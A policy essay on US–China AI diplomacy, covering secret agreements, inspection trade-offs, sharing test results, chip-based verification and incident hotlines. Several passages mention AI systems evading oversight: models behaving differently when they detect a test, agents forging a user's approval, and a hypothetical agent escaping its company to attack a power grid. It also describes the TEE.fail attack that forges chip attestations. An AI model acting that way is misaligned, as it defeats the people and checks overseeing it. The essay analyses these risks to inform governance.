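Bessent said Trump and Xi made a pledge on military AI in Shenzhen. That pledge may fall into one of these gaps. If it was binding, the State Department should report it to Congress in December, even if nobody wrote it down at the time. If it was an oral statement of intent, the act does not clearly require anyone to record it.

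Enforcement of the reporting and publication deadlines is weak. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the State Department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. It also missed the publication deadline about half the time. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026) notes that Congress withheld money for carrying out agreements it had received late in 1988–89 and 2005–07. He argues that without such penalties officials have too little incentive to comply, because they build careers on negotiating agreements and get no credit for reporting them.

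The courts may add some pressure. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, has sued the State Department over missing and late texts, and in August 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. But the suit concerns documents the department must publish by law, so it would not cover a classified deal.

### Public agreements collapse too

A successor can abandon a public agreement too. The ABM Treaty was public, ratified and precise, and it lasted 30 years, until George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002 to build missile defences. The INF Treaty also had detailed inspections, but the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and the treaty ended in 2019 when Donald Trump withdrew. Trump also withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal. Publicity gave the other parties some protection, since the ABM and INF treaties both required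 six months' notice of withdrawal. It also helped the United States win its allies' support for the charge against Russia, although Russia kept the missile.

To test the effect of secrecy fairly, researchers would need a list of agreements not chosen for their outcome, such as every deal in two governments' archives for a given decade. They could then compare secret and public deals on similar subjects. Suppose 10% of public deals and 15% of secret ones failed within ten years when the same leaders stayed in power, compared with 30% and 60% after a change of leader. The failure rate would have risen by 20 percentage points for public deals and 45 for secret ones, which would suggest that secrecy makes a change of leader more dangerous to a deal. If only 35% of secret deals had failed after a change, the increase would have been 20 points for both kinds, and secrecy would have made no difference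 to the effect of new leaders.

Even that comparison could be misleading, because governments tend to hide their most controversial deals, which might have failed anyway. A deal's success can also be misleading. In another article reprinted by Simmons and Steinberg, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Kennedy's promise about the Jupiter missiles fits that description, because he already wanted to remove them.

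There are good reasons to think that secrecy weakens a promise, but nobody has measured by how much. Better evidence would include internal records showing who broke a deal and whether that person knew about it. Historians could also compare deals exposed by accident with similar ones that stayed hidden. No such study seems to exist. Deeks found that most of the secret agreements that have come to light since 1945 respected the UN Charter, which she attributes to government lawyers and the fear of leaks. But her evidence comes mostly from the United States, and it concerns what the agreements allowed, not whether the parties kept them.

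### Could rivals hide a limit on AI?

Two governments could probably hide talks about AI for some months. Hiding a limit for years would be much harder, because the people carrying it out would include engineers, managers and data-centre operators at several companies. AI researchers often move between rival companies, and California, where many of them work, does not let employers enforce contracts that forbid this. A researcher who had seen one company limit its training runs to a certain size might join another and find the same limit there. Publicly traded companies also have to tell investors about major changes to their business.

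Satellite images would reveal some kinds of limit. Anyone can buy images of a large data centre, and the research group Epoch AI uses them, together with building permits, to estimate how much power these sites can draw. If several companies stopped building data centres at the same time, outsiders would notice. A limit on training would be harder to detect this way.

AI systems make it easier to find patterns in public information. An analyst could have a model read thousands of power contracts, job advertisements, research papers and shipping records and look for signs that companies had changed their plans together. The result might be only a suspicion, since weak demand or a chip shortage could produce the same pattern, but a suspicion is enough for a journalist to start asking questions or a legislator to demand a briefing. Rival governments could use the same methods to check on each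 other, which would make it harder for either to hide a breach.

Washington would also need a lawful way to make companies obey. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even during the Korean War. No American statute appears to give a president clear power to impose a secret limit on training. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national security, to make developers report their largest training runs, which is a much weaker requirement than stopping them.

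A president could instead ask companies to limit themselves. Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, though the Defense Production Act can protect a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. To get that protection, officials must send Congress a copy of the agreement, and the attorney general must publish a finding that it is necessary. A company could also refuse a secret request and go to court, where the government would have to explain what it had asked for.

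Beijing could give its companies a confidential instruction more easily than Washington could, since Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work and keep it secret. This would help China hide a limit, but it could also make Americans doubt the limit, because they would have no published order to read and would be unlikely to see a lawsuit from a company that objected.

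## How should rivals share what their AI models can do?

Americans would find an unpublished Chinese limit on AI easier to believe if they could check it. But inspectors looking for forbidden training in a data centre may also learn how the other country guards its models, what its military does with them, and how far ahead or behind it is. Sharing test results raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a score that reassures a rival about one danger may also show it which abilities to copy.

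### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough that cheating would probably fail. But inspections also expose other secrets, and beyond a certain point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting those secrets, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if

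minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ maximum monitoring the inspected state can safely allow.

The two states can avoid the problem if satellites and spies already provide the minimum monitoring needed, because neither state then has to admit inspectors. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare.

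Suppose that Arden agrees to limit its training runs and admits inspectors from Brell. A forbidden run would gain Arden 6 points if Brell missed it and lose Arden 4 if Brell found it and retaliated. If the inspectors have a chance *m* of finding the run, Arden's average gain from cheating is

6(1 − *m*) − 4*m* = 6 − 10*m*.

Arden has no reason to cheat once the level of monitoring, *m*, reaches 60%. The deal is worth 5 points to Brell. But Brell's inspectors learn how Arden secures its data centres, and Brell could use this to steal models or sabotage the sites, which would be worth 10*m* points. So Brell will keep the deal only if *m* is 50% or less. No level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the talks fail even if both governments want a limit.

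Now suppose that an independent inspectorate inspects Arden and tells Brell only whether Arden has complied. If 40% of the useful secrets still reach Brell through leaks or spying, exploiting them is worth 4*m* points. That is always less than 5, so any *m* of 60% or more supports a deal.

The inspectorate must also be willing to report what it finds. If it reported only three-quarters of the violations it detected, it would have to detect 80% of all violations for Brell to hear about 60%. The deal would survive if 40% of the secrets leaked to Brell, but it would fail if more than 62.5% did. A confidential recipient helps only if it can keep secrets and report violations honestly.

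### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly the trade-off can go. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which had hidden his weapons programmes but also protected his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam had suspended the programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

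Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships under construction but could not easily tell whether an aircraft factory would switch to bombers, so a limit on air power would have needed inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down.

The INF Treaty of 1987 succeeded after the negotiators redesigned the monitoring. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would detect a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their military more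 than endanger it.

The trade-off does not explain everything about arms control. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises her later book as arguing that domestic upheavals, such as a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible. But the trade-off seems likely to be severe for AI. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, so monitors would need to look closely, inside buildings that may also hold model weights, customers' data and military work.

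A cruder limit would be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell military ones from civilian ones. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on the total number of advanced chips. Inspectors would not have to find out what each chip was doing, but both countries would give up a lot of useful computing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology.

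### A recipient who can keep secrets

States face a related problem when they catch a rival cheating. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to reveal a violation but hold back because the evidence would expose how they obtained it. Suppose an engineer in one of Arden's data centres secretly tells Brell about a forbidden run. If Brell publishes the details, Arden may identify the engineer. Brell can instead tell an inspectorate in confidence, and inspectors can then choose that site for their next visit and find the run themselves.

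Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, studied how states share intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They used new data on this sharing and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

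The first finding is more convincing than the second because better protection removes a direct reason to withhold intelligence. The fall in suspected facilities could have other causes. For example, when the IAEA adopted its present confidentiality regime in 1997, a new protocol was also expanding the information that states had to provide.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that confidential reporting gives well-informed states subtle influence and conflicts with the ideal of open institutions. China might object that an AI inspectorate fed by American intelligence would mostly investigate China. But Carnegie and Carson also argue, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, that publicising violations often weakens a set of rules, because it shows that cheating is common and makes the cheater look more dangerous to other states. A third country that read about a secret training run in Arden might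 start its own.

The IAEA uses legal rules and technical controls to protect confidential information. Safeguards rules reprinted in IAEA (2026) forbid staff to disclose it to anyone except the director general and colleagues whose safeguards duties require it. According to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff classify information by sensitivity and see only what their jobs require. The agency also keeps the more highly classified data on computers with no internet connection and protects its offices with alarms and cameras.

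The International Atomic Energy Agency gives each audience a different amount of detail. Inspectors' raw data stays within the safeguards department. The department reports yearly to the 35-member Board of Governors, which then authorises a summary for the public. An AI inspectorate could do the same, giving full measurements to its own analysts, findings to the governments and a short statement of compliance to everyone else.

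Governments do not always trust these protections. In 2021, Iran complained that confidential information had been leaking from the agency for two decades. Iran had its own reasons to discredit the inspectors, but the penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows that this fear can be justified. An inspectorate also could not refuse all contact with spies. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to verification, although it creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors.

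A leak could also do more damage in AI than in nuclear inspections, because someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, while someone who steals a report on a uranium plant still has no uranium. An AI inspectorate should therefore test models at their owners' sites and never hold copies.

### From the date of a test to the model itself

"Sharing capabilities" can mean anything from announcing that a test took place to handing over a model. The table lists six kinds of disclosure and who would benefit from each.

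| Disclosure | What a rival learns | Who gains from publication | Who gains from confidential exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a developer ran a test | Which dangers the developer checks for, and perhaps that a release is near | Customers and regulators, who can spot a missing test | Governments, if the model is still secret |
| The method | How to run a comparable test, and what it might miss | Scientists who can find flaws, and smaller developers | Governments, if the test questions concern weapons or cyberattacks |
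| The score | How capable the model is and who is ahead | Voters, and defenders who need to prepare | Both governments, if a high score would attract thieves or cause alarm |
| Prompts and techniques | How to get more out of a model | Safety researchers, but also attackers and competitors | Mostly the side that receives them |
| Training compute | The size and cost of the project | Legislators and researchers watching for a breach of a ceiling | The parties to a ceiling, who need figures for each site |
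| Weights | The entire model | Users and small firms, but also attackers | The recipient, at the owner's expense |

The subject of the test matters as much as the type of disclosure. A developer loses little by publishing a score for political bias, but a precise score for hacking into power stations could help an attacker choose a model.

A score also means little unless the recipient knows how hard the testers tried to get the best performance from the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Suppose Arden reports that its model solved 20% of a set of hacking problems. With better prompts and software tools, the same model might solve 60%. To interpret the 20%, Brell needs to know which techniques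 Arden used, but Arden has good reason to hide them because they would also improve Brell's models. The two sides could agree in advance to use only techniques that both already know. Their scores would then be comparable, though they would probably understate what either model could do.

Companies already publish a good deal. When leading American developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes its tests and their results. These cards typically outline the methods and give scores for biological, cyber and autonomous abilities, and they sometimes include findings from outside testers. They usually leave out the most dangerous test questions and the training compute. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training compute, citing both competition and safety.

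In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model and reported that training had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours. Chinese companies have generally published less about dangerous capabilities, although research institutes have begun to fill the gap. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.

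The two governments could agree on a common format for publishing most test dates, general methods and scores of released models, which do not need a confidential channel. A confidential exchange would be most useful for unreleased models and for tests involving weapons or cyberattacks.

### Which safety work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues asked where rivals could cooperate on technical safety research. They considered four risks: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. They judged that it would be easier to cooperate on verification research and writing common protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

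Verification research usually looks for ways to confirm a claim somebody already made, so it need not uncover new abilities. For example, a method for proving how much compute a training run used does not improve the model. The main danger is a hidden backdoor in the verification tools that would let one side fake compliance. Researchers suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

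Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, such as the steps a company should take before releasing a model, though countries can still try to write standards that favour their own companies. Shared computing clusters carry more risk, since anyone with access could use them to build something dangerous. The risk of working together on evaluations depends on the test. Two countries could safely write a test for false or biased answers together, but a cyberattack test might require each country to reveal details of its weak points.

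These are the researchers' judgments, made in April 2025 without an experiment or a full comparison of the benefits, but they fit what governments have done before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

In the current talks, Singer similarly thinks the two countries should discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave. But they should not reveal specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He also wants officials to consult the AI companies first, because a diplomat might not recognise a trade secret.

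Some of this cooperation already happens without an agreement between the two governments. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

### Verification tools, built and unbuilt

Proposals for checking an AI agreement rely on three main methods. Parts of each exist, but no pair of rival states uses any of them to check a limit on AI.

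| Method | What exists | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Large-model notifications to the European Commission, and outside estimates of data-centre capacity | An international register of chips, with inspectors who compare it with declared work |
| Chip-based checks | Chips that can report which software they are running, and optional location software | A tamper-proof record of training that a rival would accept |
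| Secure joint testing | Joint tests by American and British government institutes, and early software that hides test data | A sealed facility where rivals test each other's models |

Compute accounting works like an audit. Inspectors calculate how much work a group of chips could have done and ask the owner to explain where it went. Suppose that a data centre in Arden has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The total is

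100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

If Arden declares a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the inspectors will ask about the other 4 × 10²⁵. Arden may have used the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a second model. The missing amount could hide a substantial run, since it is four times the 10²⁵ operations above which European Union law requires developers to notify the European Commission of a model's training. That rule relies on developers to report honestly, and nobody has a complete register of the world's AI chips to check their reports against.

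Chip-based checks would produce evidence automatically. Some Nvidia chips can already generate a signed statement about the software they are running, and in 2025 the company developed optional software that estimates a chip's location. But these features protect a customer from outsiders, while treaty checks would need to guard against the chip's owner. In October 2025 researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that lets someone with physical access to a server and under $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys and forge such statements. A government that wanted to cheat would have far more money and unlimited access to its own servers.

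Chinese officials would also distrust any American monitoring device, as their questions to Nvidia about backdoors showed. Bucknall and colleagues mention designs that would work independently of the AI chip, which might let the two countries build and inspect the monitor together. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), combine chip features with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that a country that cheated would have to defeat several methods at once. They warn that many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

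Secure joint testing would work like the missile sensor. Arden would load its model into a sealed computer and Brell would load its secret questions. The computer would release only the score, then erase everything else. American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, but allies can share far more than rivals. The United States and China would have to trust the computer, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

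Governments that want a limit soon could send more inspectors where technical verification methods are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace these methods. But this worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because people inside a data centre learn more than a well-designed sensor would reveal. Investing early in verification tools could therefore make possible an agreement that neither side would accept today.

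### Flattering scores and provocative ones

Governments can share accurate results and still mislead. Arden might run ten tests and report only the three that make its model look safe, or use weak prompts so that a dangerous model scores low. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state has reason to reveal any information that helps it, with or without an agreement. The rival should therefore wonder most about the results it has not seen. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on the tests before either knows the results. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which would mislead even an honest government.

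A more troubling objection is that honest disclosure could speed up a race. If Brell learns that Arden's model is a year ahead at cyberattacks, Brell's military will ask for more money. Disclosing weakness can also be risky, as Britain feared in the 1930s. But secrecy does not prevent a race either, because a government with no information may assume the worst. The effect of disclosure probably depends on what the rival already believes. Results should calm a rival whose fears were exaggerated, but could alarm one that did not know it was behind. Confirming only that a model is below an agreed danger level would reveal less than sharing an exact score.

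The talks themselves can look like intelligence gathering. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who defended the dialogue on those grounds. She said it would help Americans see China's successes and failures, and asked how they could otherwise understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade American sceptics, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it good reason to share less.

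### The dispute over copied models

The Trump administration's complaints about distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, add to the distrust. Companies often distil their own models legitimately, but American developers forbid competitors to distil theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

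The evidence comes largely from American companies that compete with the accused and have access to the account records. DeepSeek had denied an earlier accusation in material published with a 2025 paper in *Nature*, saying that its R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although its web training data might have contained some text written by OpenAI's models.

A joint test would give a copier very little by comparison. If each side's model answered 5,000 questions, each would produce about 0.03% as many exchanges as Anthropic described, and a sealed test would release none of the answers. Sharing prompts or detailed descriptions of training would help a copier more. The political damage may matter more, because a US official who proposes sharing anything with Chinese laboratories is likely to be told that those laboratories have already stolen enough.

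Copying would also complicate a limit on training compute. A developer that learns from a stronger model's answers can reach the same capability with less compute of its own. It could accurately declare compute below the limit and still have a more capable model than that amount of compute would normally produce. Brell would therefore need capability tests as well as compute figures.

### Bessent's offer and China's demand for reciprocity

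The official American proposal is modest. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in his November speech would cover methods more than scores, and he did not offer access to models. He also warned there against illusions about the differences between the United States and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

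Even an exchange of methods could be awkward for Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 that created a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The benchmark is classified because its thresholds could reveal details of American cyber operations. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main group of AI testers, to pause publishing its evaluation reports while the order took effect. Bessent therefore cannot simply hand over the tests that matter most to American security agencies.

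US testing of AI models for nuclear risks offers a partial example. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting. They also helped build software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and other American developers are receiving the method behind it. The government has kept its nuclear knowledge secret while sharing a safeguard based on it. China and the United States might share safeguards with each other in the same way, since neither wants AI to help other countries or terrorists build nuclear weapons.

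Chinese experts want the exchange to go both ways. According to AI Safety China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed model-testing methods and red-teaming among subjects for mutual exchange, but warned that China would not accept being "folded passively into" rules that the United States alone had defined. This was her own view, not an official demand. Some Chinese researchers also argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily read this argument as pressure to share sensitive technology.

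Equal exchange is harder because the two countries' institutions differ. CAISI tests models itself. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Beijing would have to name a laboratory with the skill to run the tests and the authority to share the results.

The two countries could start by writing a test together, for example on whether a model helps with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Each would run it on one of its own released models. Before exchanging results, each could send the other a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the report. Both would then reveal their reports at the same time, so neither could adjust its answers after seeing the other's. The fingerprint would not prove that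 the results were honest, but the other side could check them by repeating the test if the model's weights were public, as many Chinese developers' are. American companies rarely publish the weights of their best models, so the United States would have to offer another way to check, such as supervised access to a released model through its ordinary interface.

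## Should AI incidents be reported privately or in public?

An AI accident may leave governments only minutes to react, while agreeing on how to exchange test results can take them months. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escapes from a company in Arden and breaks into Brell's power grid. Brell's leaders must quickly decide whether Arden attacked them, so Arden needs to tell them what it knows. Engineers in both countries then need to find the cause, and later other developers and governments need to learn how to prevent the same accident. These three jobs call for different degrees of secrecy.

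| | Urgent alert | Technical exchange | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, and help it protect itself | Find the cause and check the repair | Let everyone else learn |
| Timing | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks | Once the details no longer help attackers |
| Content | What happened, where, whether it is still going on, whom to contact | Logs, causes, failed safeguards | Cause, harm and changes made |
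| Audience | Duty officers and leaders | A few engineers and officials | Anyone |

The alert should be private mainly because first reports of an accident are often wrong. If Arden's president announced on television that a runaway agent had attacked Brell, Brell's leader would come under pressure to retaliate before anybody knew whether the report was true. The two states can still disclose that the line exists, as the United States and China do.

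The technical exchange needs more secrecy, and for longer. Logs that show how one agent got past its safeguards could help someone build another that does the same. Engineers will also admit mistakes more readily if reporters and lawyers can't read what they write. The Standing Consultative Commission gave American and Soviet officials this kind of privacy when they discussed suspected breaches of the SALT agreements.

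A record of past AI accidents is useful only to people who can read it. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) argues that nobody can work out how AI risks develop without a record of past cases. If two governments kept that record to themselves, developers in other countries, such as India or France, could not learn from it.

Public registers of AI incidents count different things. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a Chinese commentary, cites two of them. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control between February and early August 2026, such as agents forging a user's approval. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sorts press reports into "incidents", which caused harm, and "hazards",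 which might. One of its entries, *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), classified news about possible diplomatic talks as a hazard. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists unclear definitions, late detection and the difficulty of getting companies to disclose incidents among the main problems.

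An alert line needs a much higher threshold than a register. The Centre recorded 306 cases in July. If governments had sent an alert for each one, duty officers would have received about ten a day and would soon have stopped reading them carefully.

### What the September agreement leaves open

The US–China incident channel went from proposal to published commitment in less than a week. The day after Bessent proposed it, Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Five days later, both governments had announced it. Neither is known to have set a start date, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that Bessent's November speech did not give one.

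Huxiu argues that China accepted the dialogue but not the hotline. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had referred a question about the hotline to other departments, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had called it a concept. But the Chinese text of the summit results commits both sides to establishing the hotline, so any reluctance in Beijing is probably about its terms.

The most contested issue is how serious an incident must be before it is reported. According to Huxiu, American press reports described a hotline for incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as a runaway system causing sabotage or an AI attack on critical infrastructure. The published texts do not specify who decides whether an incident is that serious. Huxiu attributes China's caution to a fear that Washington would write the definition alone and could then use the hotline to pressure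 China.

If each government decides for itself when to send an alert, it can stay silent about anything embarrassing, but if they have to decide together, they must talk before either can send one. They could avoid both problems by letting each side send an alert whenever it chooses and ask about anything it has noticed. The other side would have to answer questions within a set time, even if only to say that it was still investigating.

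A government also cannot pass on what its companies have not reported. A 2025 California law generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. The two sets of rules cover different events, so the comparison is rough. But if Washington promised to alert Beijing within an hour, it would need a faster way to hear from American laboratories. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, described the missing role for companies as a key gap in the proposal.

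Nobody has said publicly who will follow up an alert, either. Asia Society warns that an endorsement by two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise further action.

### Who should staff the line

Researchers have published more detail than the governments have about how AI incidents could be reported. The two most detailed designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and Karson Elmgren co-wrote both.

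*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations by Karson and Koh on the Logogram site, proposes a narrow line for urgent notices. It would cover accidents, loss of control, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and model theft by third parties. Participation would be voluntary, and neither side could use the line to accuse the other or exchange intelligence. Officials would send routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working.

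They would put civilians in charge. The US State Department would lead for the American side, with technical help from CAISI, which tests AI for the government. For China, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, or the regulator would lead. Both arrangements leave out the officials who now run the talks, from the US Treasury and the Chinese trade side.

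In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum where officials and industry representatives would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, write the alert procedures and review each incident afterwards. The first design concentrates on the urgent alert, and this one adds the technical exchange. The two are compatible, and neither includes a public record.

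Other proposals differ mainly over whether soldiers or civilians should answer:

| Proposal | Form | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Karson and Koh | Voluntary notices of urgent incidents | Diplomats and civilian AI agencies |
| Godek and Elmgren | Standing forum with specialist subgroups | Officials and companies, with military and civilian cyber experts |
| Jiang Tianjiao, Fudan University | Hotline for AI incidents | The two militaries |
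| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Named emergency contacts, to build on later | The relevant agencies |

Jiang favors a military line because of its speed, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Karson and Koh answer that military channels are especially likely to be cut off in a political quarrel. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) points out that either arrangement would be difficult because most of the expertise is in companies and universities, while only governments can manage a crisis. The named contacts she proposes would be quick to set up but would need engineers they could reach at night.

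*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, emphasizes regular contact before an emergency. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. By Lonergan's standard, the channel would succeed if it prevented a misunderstanding, even without limiting AI. But because the measure is voluntary, a state that stays silent faces no penalty.

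### Lines that worked and calls nobody answered

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated and give leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. The message gave the Soviet side a fact it could check when it might have misread the planes' purpose, and an AI alert should do something similar.

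The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with the more routine danger of American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassing each other. It banned simulated attacks and set out signals for crews to announce manoeuvres. The two navies reported problems through their attachés and met every year to review them. Dangerous encounters became rarer, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. These reviews resemble the technical exchange in the three-part scheme, since officers could discuss who had done what without a public quarrel.

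The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air but, unlike the 1972 agreement, did not include rules of conduct. It did not prevent the collision near Hainan in 2001, and diplomats settled that crisis through other channels. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren take the agreement as a model because regular meetings on a narrow subject have survived bad periods. They are right that the meetings survived, but the two countries went without them for about 20 months when relations were at their worst.

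The telephone lines have a poorer record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade and again after the Hainan collision. China also did not use a separate defence line during the 2022 Taiwan visit or the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States. Calls on that line need 48 hours' notice. The Belgrade case is the most worrying for AI, because the side that had made the mistake was trying to explain it.

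Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne, blames the Chinese chain of command. She says officials will not talk to the Americans until the leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If she is right, a civilian line would not solve the problem. The hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 connected national leaders rather than armed forces.

A written alert would help more than a phone call. The sender could deliver the facts even if nobody in Beijing had permission to discuss them. A duty officer could confirm receipt without giving an opinion, and both governments could agree in advance that confirming receipt would not count as a concession. China has taken calls, though, when it wanted to hear what the caller had to say. In October 2020 and January 2021, Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart to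 assure him that the United States was not planning an attack.

### What Chernobyl changed

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television broadcast a short announcement that evening.

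Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state must "forthwith" notify the countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add what it knows about the cause, the release of radiation and the weather. Each state names a contact available around the clock. Recipients may use the information freely unless the notifying country marks it as confidential.

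The convention's threshold would suit AI better than one based on "serious threats to national security". A state has to report if radiation could cross a border and matter to another country's safety, but it doesn't have to admit fault or judge anyone's intentions. An AI version might require an alert when an uncontrolled system could reach computers abroad and cause serious harm there.

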